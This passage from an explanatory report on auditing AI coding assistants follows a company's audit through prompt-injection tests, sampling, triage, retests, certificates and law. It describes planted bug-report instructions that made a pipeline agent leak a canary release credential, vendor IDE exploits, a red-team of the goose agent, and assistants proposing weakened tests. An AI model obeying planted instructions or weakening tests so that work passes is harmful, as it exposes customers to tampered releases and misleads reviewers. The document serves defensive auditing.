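Next, the auditors read the vendors' documents and Larkfield's policies, and list every claim that a test could disprove. They have good reason to be sceptical, as Vaughan cites a finding that 83% of the defences claimed for AI agents lack independent verification. One claim on the list comes from Larkfield's own IT department, whose dashboard shows the central policy for Claude Code installed on every laptop.

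To check the settings, the auditors choose 60 of the 400 laptops at random, in proportion to their operating systems: 36 Macs, 18 Windows machines and six that run Linux. If a fault affected 5% of the laptops, a random sample of 60 would include at least one affected laptop about 95% of the time, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. The sample would more likely than not miss a fault on 1% of the laptops, and six Linux machines are too few to show much about the rest. The auditors therefore add the laptops of all nine developers who can publish releases.

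During the traffic capture on the three test laptops, one for each operating system, both assistants contacted only addresses that their vendors document, and none of the canary secrets in excluded files left the machine.

### The isolated copy and the merged code

The testers build a copy of the pipeline with canary secrets in place of the real credentials. They write 30 bug reports with planted instructions and submit each one four times from an outside account. In seven of the 120 runs, the agent sends the canary that stands in for the release credential to a server the testers control. All seven of these runs used one of just three reports.

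Meanwhile, an auditor and one of Larkfield's senior developers examine 120 of the 12,000 changes merged in the previous three months. The review takes 60 hours, at half an hour per change. They also run static analysis and an AI review agent on the same changes and get 340 alerts.

### Triage

Triage turns alerts into a list of problems to fix. The auditors first merge alerts with the same cause, then try to confirm each remaining problem, and finally judge how much harm it could do at this company. At Larkfield, merging reduces 340 alerts to 52 distinct problems, and the auditors confirm nine of them.

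*The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published by the security company Theori in July 2026, describes a larger example. A researcher ran the company's automated scanner, Xint, on 28 applications. AI models had built 27 of them from scratch, and the other was a mature content management system that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

| Step | All applications | 27 new applications | Rewritten system |
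|---|---|---|---|
| Raw alerts | 8,827 | 2,160 | 6,667 |
| Distinct findings | 513 | 260 | 253 |
| Validated findings | 434 | 196 | 238 |

About 5% of the alerts became validated findings. Most of the drop came from merging duplicates rather than rejecting false alarms. The researcher rejected 79 of the 513 distinct findings (15%). The rejection rate was 25% for the new applications and 6% for the rewritten system, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a scanner's error rate on one kind of software holds for another.

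The study gives contradictory accounts of how the researcher validated the findings. In one, demonstrations proved that an attacker could exploit all 434. In the other, the checks relied on the source code and involved no live exploits. The researcher also did the whole job in a week. Forty hours would leave less than five minutes for each of the 513 findings, so software must have done much of the checking. A client who receives a number like 434 should ask what "validated" means and try to reproduce a few randomly chosen findings.

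Assessing severity also requires human judgement. The largest group, with 93 findings, were flaws that could let someone overload a server or run up its costs. Most received a high score on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Xint warns that many of these attacks would work only under certain conditions, such as after an attacker had filled the database, and recommends treating the number of high scores as an upper bound on the real impact.

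Authorisation flaws made up 11% of the findings in the small new applications and 28% in the large rewritten system. Xint attributes the difference to size, because a large application has hundreds of places where a permission check could be missing. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one large system, which also had a different history. Larkfield's auditors still spent extra time on permission checks in its largest application.

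### Findings, repairs and the retest

Larkfield's report contains 14 findings: the nine code flaws and five problems with the deployment. The three most serious are:

| Finding | Severity | Evidence | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's bug report can make the pipeline agent leak the credential for publishing releases | Critical | 7 of 120 runs leaked the canary | Remove the credential from the job and limit its GitHub token to adding labels | Attempts to publish or change code with the job's access all fail |
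| Windows laptops ignore the central policy for Claude Code | High | Testers could switch off approval on all 18 in the sample | Move the policy file to the location that current versions read | 28 of 30 newly chosen laptops pass; a week later, all 120 pass |
| Developers merge weakened tests without explanation | Medium | 5 of 120 changes | Require a named reviewer for any change to a test | An unapproved change fails to merge; 60 later changes all have approval |

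The pipeline finding is critical because an attacker could change what Larkfield's customers install. For the retest, the tester adds 20 new planted texts to the original 30 and again runs each one four times. The agent follows a planted instruction in nine of the 200 runs, but can do no more than add a wrong label. The attack success rate has hardly changed, but the repair works because the job no longer has the release credential. The job still needs a key for Anthropic's API, which the agent could leak. Larkfield sets a low spending limit on the key and records the remaining risk as accepted.

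The dashboard had missed the Windows problem because the policy file was still in Claude Code's old location. Two laptops failed the first retest because they hadn't connected to the device management system since the repair, so the finding stays open until they connect.

The five weakened tests make up 4.2% of the sampled changes. With a sample of 120, the true rate could be from about 1.4% to 9.5%, or roughly 170 to 1,140 of the 12,000 changes. Session transcripts show that an assistant proposed the weaker test in three of the five cases. The transcripts for the other two had expired.

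A retest is worth paying for because first repairs are often incomplete. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* gives the timeline of a flaw that several AI editors had inherited. Google closed the report twice before accepting it. It released a fix on 26 December 2025, but Koi pointed out the same day that some of the problem remained. Google marked it as fixed on 1 January. Cursor had fixed its version a month earlier.

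Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* notes that a fix for a flaw in an AI system may not change the model or the source code. A tester therefore can't confirm the fix just by looking for a code change, and has to repeat the original attack and attempt the harmful action directly.

Sometimes the vendor declines to fix the product. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* describes a flaw in Cursor that could let a malicious repository run code when a developer opened it. Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025, but Cursor had not fixed it more than six months and nearly 200 releases later. The company said customers are responsible for judging the repositories they open, while Mindgard argued that people open unfamiliar repositories to inspect them.

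Mindgard has the stronger case, because a customer can't judge a repository without opening it. If Larkfield used Cursor, it could have its developers open unfamiliar repositories only in disposable virtual machines, and the auditor would test that setup instead of the vendor's fix.

### How real audits compare

Mindgard has done one of the broadest reviews of coding tools, covering OpenAI Codex, Amazon Kiro, Google Antigravity, Cursor and others. Piotr Ryciak presented the research at a conference in March, and Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes it. According to Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, the review found 37 vulnerabilities in more than 15 tools, all of which could let an attacker run code, steal data or get around a sandbox. Enyioha works on OpenCode, one of the affected tools.

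The review groups the flaws into 25 patterns and lists nine kinds of control that would block them. Requiring approval for configuration files would stop nine of the patterns, and controls on outgoing traffic would block all six routes the researchers found for stealing data. A company can use this to decide what to repair first. Vendors disagreed about whether some of the patterns were vulnerabilities, including changes made to a folder after it was trusted.

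Mindgard's review covers far more products than Larkfield's audit, but customers can't tell from it which flaws their own settings would block. Mindgard also keeps a running count of vulnerabilities in all the AI products it tests, most recently in its *Disclosures*. By late November 2026, it had reported 156 vulnerabilities. Vendors had accepted 132 of them and patched 98, leaving about a quarter of the accepted flaws without a confirmed fix.

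Published reports from audit firms give more detail about scope and effort, though the best examples concern other kinds of AI product. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) examines a service that summarises WhatsApp messages with AI and is meant to hide them even from Meta's staff. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025 on the design, infrastructure and code. They reported 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

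Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta resolved 16 issues before launch and partly addressed four. Meta did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each in the report's appendix.

Some of the lessons apply to coding assistants. In one of the high-severity issues, the service trusted the security patch level reported by its hardware without checking a signed record from the manufacturer. Larkfield's auditors would have made a similar mistake if they had trusted the dashboard. Trail of Bits adds that testers could have caught many of the 28 issues by checking how the system responds when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

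NCC Group (2025) audited the same service in the first half of 2025, using 115 person-days from specialist teams in cryptography, hardware and AI. heise online's *Writing Help* adds NCC Group's 21 findings to Trail of Bits' 28 and reports 49 vulnerabilities. That total is misleading, because the two firms may have found some of the same problems and 12 of the 28 were informational. Larkfield's 48 person-days are fewer than either firm spent on this one service, but Larkfield's auditors don't have to review the assistants' source code.

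The closest public equivalent to a deployment audit is probably Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*. Block, a payments company, developed the open-source agent goose, and its security staff tried to use it to compromise their colleagues. Their first campaign ran for about five days without success. In the second, several employees followed the testers' instructions, but a typing error stopped the attack. The third compromised an employee's laptop, but Block's detection team noticed quickly and isolated it.

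Block then restricted which outside calendar invitations employees see, made goose display the instructions in shared workflows before running them, and improved its monitoring. Unlike Larkfield's audit, the exercise tested whether anyone would notice a successful attack. But it didn't sample machines at random or cover merged code or contracts, and Block doesn't describe a retest.

### AI agents as auditors

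AI agents are already good at finding flaws in code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which engineers use AI to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. By 22 June, they had submitted 64 sets of code changes and 51 problem reports, and maintainers had closed 19 of the reports with a fix. These figures leave out most of the private reports. Trail of Bits also says that GPT-5.5-Cyber took one day to build a campaign that tests a compression library with many unusual inputs, work that used to take skilled researchers weeks.

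Agents can also find flaws that pattern-matching scanners tend to miss. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports that its open-source auditing agent is very effective at finding ways around login checks and cases where one user can access another's data. In Theori's study, Xint took about 40 minutes per application, including validation, while Theori estimates that a human tester would need at least a day. Theori sells Xint, so its estimate may favor the product, but the difference is too large for marketing alone to explain.

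Testing a running application causes more trouble. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a comparison by the security firm Doyensec of two AI testing platforms, Aikido and XBOW, on two open-source web applications. Both platforms found real vulnerabilities, but the testing also changed or deleted test accounts, generated thousands of emails, and ran into limits on repeated requests. Aikido sponsored the study but took no part in collecting or presenting the results. Using an isolated copy of the application would prevent some of these problems.

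PentesterLab describes an experiment that compared a group of coordinated agents with agents that each worked separately on an assigned part of the code. The coordinated group found many issues that the others missed, but the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little, so each approach must have missed a good deal.

An auditor can use the overlap between two agents' findings to estimate roughly how many flaws both missed. Suppose one agent finds 30 real flaws and another finds 24, with eight in common. The first agent found eight of the second's 24, or a third. If it found about a third of all the flaws, there are about 90 in total. The two agents together found 46, so about 44 remain. This estimate assumes that the agents search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. The true total is higher if both agents find the same easy flaws, and may be lower if they specialise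 in different kinds.

Larkfield's auditors test the review agent more directly by planting 20 known flaws in a copy of the code. The agent finds 14. With only 20 flaws, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The test still shows that the agent can't replace the people reading the 120 changes.

People also check what the agents report. In *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*, a software maintainer describes most of the 17 bugs as mechanical, with simple fixes. A coding agent can typically write a fix in about ten minutes, and the maintainer then reviews every line. SRLabs argues that this kind of checking now limits the work more than finding flaws does. For open-source software, a finding reduces risk only after the maintainers accept it, merge and release a fix, and users install it. A company that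 buys an AI audit should therefore budget at least as carefully for confirming and fixing flaws as for finding them.

An auditing agent is as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other agent. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cautions against carelessly giving such agents privileged access. Larkfield's auditors run theirs on an isolated machine with a read-only copy of the code and no credentials. They also need permission to use an agent on someone else's closed-source software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies the same condition to Anthropic's own research.

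Agents can do much of the searching and help reproduce some flaws. They can't grant permission to test a vendor's servers, and they shouldn't accept a risk on the company's behalf. The lead auditor also has to learn things that aren't in any file, such as which developers quietly use a personal account.

### When the results expire

An audit can become outdated before it ends. During Block's first campaign, a full update to the calendar tool that goose used made the attack much less effective. If Block had stopped testing then, it might have credited its defences with a result that came partly from this unrelated update. Employees could also choose from many models, and a test that worked with one might fail with another.

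The two WhatsApp audits from 2025 are also becoming dated. Meta published new versions of *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), its technical description of the service, in March and October 2026, so anyone relying on the audit reports has to find out what changed.

AI models change quickly, and an auditor may be unable to repeat a test on the same model. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) notes that developers who built their tools around a single model have already seen it become unavailable. Auditors should save their planted texts, tasks and scoring rules separately from any one model, so they can run the same test on its successor.

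Larkfield agrees on these reasons for a retest:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the default model, or the company enables a new one | Planted-instruction tests, a small sample of merged code, retention terms |
| An update changes permissions, the sandbox, defaults or the location of settings | Settings checks on each operating system |
| An agent gains a tool, credential or source of outside text | Tests of everything the agent can now reach |
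| Someone edits a pipeline workflow that runs an agent | Isolated test of that workflow |
| The vendor changes its terms, subcontractors or telemetry | Contract review and traffic capture |
| Researchers publish a flaw, or the vendor has a breach | Version check, search of the logs, replacement of exposed credentials |
| A year passes, or six months for the pipeline agent | Full audit of that part |

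The last row is a judgement, and a company whose agents change every week might choose shorter intervals. Vendors don't announce every change, so Larkfield also needs checks that run without waiting for an event. Underhill recommends continuous validation as software, dependencies and default settings change, and suggests that companies practise responding to a compromised agent. Commercial tools can do some of this work, such as a scanner for code editors that Cisco describes, which inspects MCP server settings and skills, then continues to monitor for tampering.

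Larkfield sets up five checks of its own:

- Every day, each laptop reports its assistant versions and attempts one harmless action that the policy forbids. This would have exposed the problem with the Windows laptops, which the dashboard missed.
- A program compares the hashes of rules files, hooks and tool definitions with the approved versions.
- Canary secrets on a few laptops and in the pipeline copy raise an alarm if anyone uses them.
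- The repository blocks changes to tests, dependencies and workflow files until a named reviewer approves them.
- Every week, the pipeline copy runs 30 planted texts against whichever model and harness version are current.

Each check has an owner, listed in the inventory, who decides whether a failure calls for a wider retest. The weekly run is useful mainly for noticing sudden changes. Even if none of the 30 texts works, up to about 10% of similar texts might, so Larkfield keeps the release credential out of the job whatever the results.

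## What do official guidance, certificates and laws require?

Larkfield's auditors chose most of their own criteria. A company can also take criteria from official guidance, which rarely binds private firms but is often specific enough to test against.

### Guidance on code assistants

In their joint report *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, recommend a systematic risk analysis before a company introduces an assistant, company accounts instead of private ones, and written rules on which tools may handle which data. They also want developers to review and understand all generated code. An auditor can check whether the risk analysis came first by comparing its date with that of the first licence.

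They also recommend that quality and security teams grow, or become more productive, as developers produce more code. An auditor should therefore compare the number of merged changes with total review time. If merged changes rise by 60% and total review time stays the same, each change gets about 38% less review time. They also recommend that programmers be able to keep the business running without AI, for example during an incident. A team could test this by switching off its assistant for a day.

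The report (ANSSI, 2024) came out in October 2024, before coding agents were common. The agencies hold vendors particularly responsible for limiting prompt injection and advise customers to ask what the vendor has done about it. A letter from the vendor would satisfy that advice, but it is weak evidence that an agent able to run commands is protected.

In guidance updated in December 2025, the UK Government tells its own developers to commit only changes they understand. An auditor can't tell from approval records whether they do, but could pick ten recent changes and ask their authors to explain them. The government also warns teams not to build a pipeline that depends on a specific response from a model, unless they test the responses extensively and accept that the pipeline will often break. An auditor could apply this warning to a review bot whose approval lets a change through.

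*SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard for engineers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has ten mandatory requirements in its March 2026 version. Engineers must mark AI-assisted changes, for example with "[AI-assisted]" in the commit message, and a suitably qualified person must approve them before they reach production. Checking only the marked changes for approval would miss any that nobody marked, so the auditor should start from the assistant's session logs and check whether the resulting commits have the marker. Other requirements, such as "plan for the worst", are too general to test until a team writes down what it would do if, say, the assistant leaked a production key.

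The Ministry of Justice's *AI Coding Assistant Strategy* (2026), a draft from June, approves five tools: GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and AWS Kiro. The ministry hadn't yet confirmed a secure configuration for any of them, and it didn't know how much of its staff's AI coding used approved tools. By March 2027, it aims to have confirmed secure configurations for all approved tools and to have all AI coding done with them. The first target counts tools rather than machines, so an auditor would still need to check a sample of laptops. The ministry also aims for zero confirmed data exposures, but it could meet that target simply by not looking for leaks.

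The ministry requires its developers to use standard prompts and expects these to keep agents within approved security and data-handling boundaries. Neither a prompt nor a rules file can enforce those boundaries, so the auditor should ask which permission rules and network limits enforce them.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's position in 2026

In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations, but it also sees AI as an opportunity because people write flawed code too. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that, in NCSC research, defects per line stayed about the same while the amount of source code in systems doubled every 42 months on average. At those rates, the total number of defects would also double every 42 months.

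Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists the safeguards that the NCSC's Dave Chismon proposed, including tools that write secure code by default, evidence of a model's origin, and AI reviews of all code, whoever wrote it. Most of these are tasks for toolmakers. Deployers can more easily apply his proposal that fixed rules should limit what code can do, instead of one AI being expected to restrain another. By that standard, Claude Code's deny rules count as a control, but the classifier in its auto mode does not.

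The joint guidance from the NCSC, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and others, published in May, is stricter. It says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A company that lets an agent edit payment code is not following this advice, and the Ministry of Justice may find the advice hard to follow with the tools it has approved. An auditor can reasonably ask such a company to record why it departed from the advice and what it did to reduce the risk. The agencies also warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only when the agent starts. To test for this, the auditor can withdraw a permission during a session and see whether the next call that needs it fails.

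*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on interim advice that the NCSC issued in August after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. The interim advice recommends that each agent have its own identity and short-lived credentials, that a named person be responsible for it, and that the organisation be able to halt it immediately. Many agents that run on laptops would not meet the identity recommendation because they act through the developer's account. An auditor can test whether an agent can be halted by starting a long, harmless job, asking the responsible person to stop it, and timing how long that takes.

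The NCSC also ranks agents by their network access, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). At level 1, an agent can reach the whole internet. Level 2 limits it to approved addresses and level 3 to the model's own service. At level 4, the model runs inside the sandbox and the agent has no outside access. An assistant that uses a provider's model over the internet can achieve level 3 at most.

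Heaton, a consultant, argues that level 2 closes the route for leaking data. That is true only if attackers can't receive data at any approved address, but the trusted lists in Cursor and Claude Code have both included addresses where they could.

### What the certificates examine

Vendors often offer certificates as evidence of security. Three are especially relevant here:

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
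|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | Whether a service company's security controls worked over a stated period | How an organisation manages AI, including its risks and responsibilities | An AI agent's controls and its responses to test attacks |
| Issued by | An independent accounting firm, as a report | An accredited certification body | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), after an audit by a firm it has accredited |
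| Renewed | Usually every year | Every three years, with annual checks | Every year, with technical tests each quarter |
| Leaves out | Agent-specific risks such as prompt injection | The behaviour of a particular agent | Any agent, tool or data flow that the vendor didn't include |

None of the three examines how a particular customer has configured the assistant.

Fini, a vendor of AI agents, describes SOC 2 Type II as an auditor's report on controls over a stated period. The report can list controls that failed during that period, and it may leave out suppliers that handle part of the service. It usually also lists controls that the customer has to operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. Customers have to read the report to find these details, because the badge on the vendor's website doesn't show them.

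For ISO/IEC 42001, auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then check how it works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* adds requirements for the certification bodies that audit AI management systems.

Several major vendors hold at least one of these. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, a month before it released Claude Code, so the original audit can't have examined the finished product in use. Later annual checks may have covered its development. Anthropic also offers customers a SOC 2 Type II report. Cursor's security page lists one too, and GitHub has included Copilot's business plans in its own report since 2024. OpenAI's report covers its API and business versions of ChatGPT. Because the scope can change with each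 report, an auditor should look for the assistant by name in the latest version. A report on ChatGPT's business service, for example, may not cover the Codex program on a developer's laptop.

#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing an agent's behaviour. The startup AIUC launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against it, says AIUC tests systems in production for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and the auditing firm then examines the evidence. Sensiba, another auditor, says its work includes production code, configuration and logs, and that the tests use thousands of adversarial prompts. The British certification company BSI (unrelated to the German agency) also audits operational controls for AIUC-1.

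Fin sells customer-service agents, and its *AIUC-1 Certification* focuses on customer-service risks. But AIUC-1 now has an extension for coding agents, described in a white paper from Lovable, a platform for building software with AI. The extension covers agents that produce code, database structures and deployed applications rather than text for a person to read.

The security executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor chooses which agent to certify, and with which tools. It also chooses and pays the auditor, as with SOC 2. A greater concern is that AIUC itself wrote the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before the tests, so it partly checks the results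 of its own advice.

Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis to products whose issuers paid them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but its strength depends on how many certified vendors buy the insurance and which losses it covers. The insurance might not cover a leak of a customer's source code. The technical tests are still useful evidence, especially if the vendor shares the success rates and says whether the attackers adapted to the agent's defences.

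### What the law requires

Most of the new laws on AI apply to companies that develop models, and few of their duties fall on a company that only uses a code assistant. This is the position in December 2026:

| Law | Model developer | Assistant vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; risk controls for the most capable models | Depends on the product's use and whether the vendor also develops the model | Few duties for ordinary coding |
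| EU Cyber Resilience Act | None from developing a model alone | Report exploited flaws now; meet full product-security rules from December 2027 | None as a user, but the same duties as a vendor for software products it sells |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None, unless it also develops frontier models | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Same as California | None |
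| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Same as California | None |

#### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model must give technical information to companies that build products on it. A vendor such as Cursor can ask for this information when it uses another company's model, but the assistant's customers have no such right. Developers of the most capable models must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

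The EU AI Act lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use of AI, but not writing code. If a manager used AI to score developers from their session logs, the company could take on much heavier duties than it has for using the assistant itself.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software products sold in the EU, generally including code editors and command-line agents. Since 11 September 2026, a vendor that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, the vendor will also have to assess the product's risks, ship it with secure default settings, keep a software bill of materials and provide security updates.

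The vendor will normally have to publish information about each vulnerability once it has released a fix, so a silent fix like the one for Cursor's built-in browser would be much harder to justify. The Act doesn't require vendors to publish the bill of materials, so customers may still need to ask for it in the contract.

If Larkfield sells installed software in the EU, it has the same duties as any other manufacturer, even for flaws in code that an assistant wrote. If its developers give an assistant personal data, Larkfield also has duties under data-protection law and must have a suitable contract with any provider that processes the data on its behalf.

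#### US states

The state laws deal with severe risks from frontier models. California's law, for instance, concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from a stolen release credential at one software company would normally fall far below those thresholds.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that since January, California has required safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 15 days. New York's rules will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

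Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits may give customers better evidence about how Anthropic or OpenAI manages severe risks, but they are unlikely to show whether an agent in a customer's pipeline has a credential it doesn't need.

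### Can a deployer rely on a vendor's certificate?

Customers have strong practical reasons to rely on certificates, because one competent audit that many of them can read saves everyone a lot of time. NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing a single WhatsApp service. If 1,000 customers each repeated a review of that size on the same assistant, they would use 115,000 person-days, or more than 500 working years. Few of them could get access to the vendor's source code and staff anyway, and a vendor that answered every customer separately would have less time to fix flaws.

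But even the most thorough certification of Claude Code would not have covered Larkfield's three most serious findings, because all three came from Larkfield's own settings and practices.

Certificates also cover a limited period. Mindgard counted nearly 200 releases of Cursor in just over six months, so at that rate almost 400 would appear during a one-year certificate. An auditor could say something useful about all of them by testing the vendor's process for approving releases, but not by testing the behaviour of a particular version.

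A deployer can therefore reasonably rely on a recent report for controls that only the vendor can operate, such as who may enter its data centres, how it approves releases and which employees can read customers' code. It should first check:

- that the report names the assistant, and not just the company or another product
- that the period is recent and covers the service the company uses
- which controls failed, and what the vendor did about them
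- which suppliers the report leaves out
- which controls it expects the customer to operate

Cursor's breach showed why it matters which suppliers an audit report excludes. If the report excludes a supplier that stores session transcripts, the deployer needs separate evidence about that supplier or must keep transcripts from reaching it. For AIUC-1, Zeltser also advises buyers to identify the model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

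The deployer still has to test its own settings, permissions, credentials and merged code. The AI Engineering Lab's *Senior leaders and decision-makers* describes a similar division of responsibility within the UK government. The lab gives departments assessment templates and documents about vendors' security so that they don't have to start from scratch. It also offers guidance on configuration, but it doesn't approve a department's security, which remains subject to the department's own governance.
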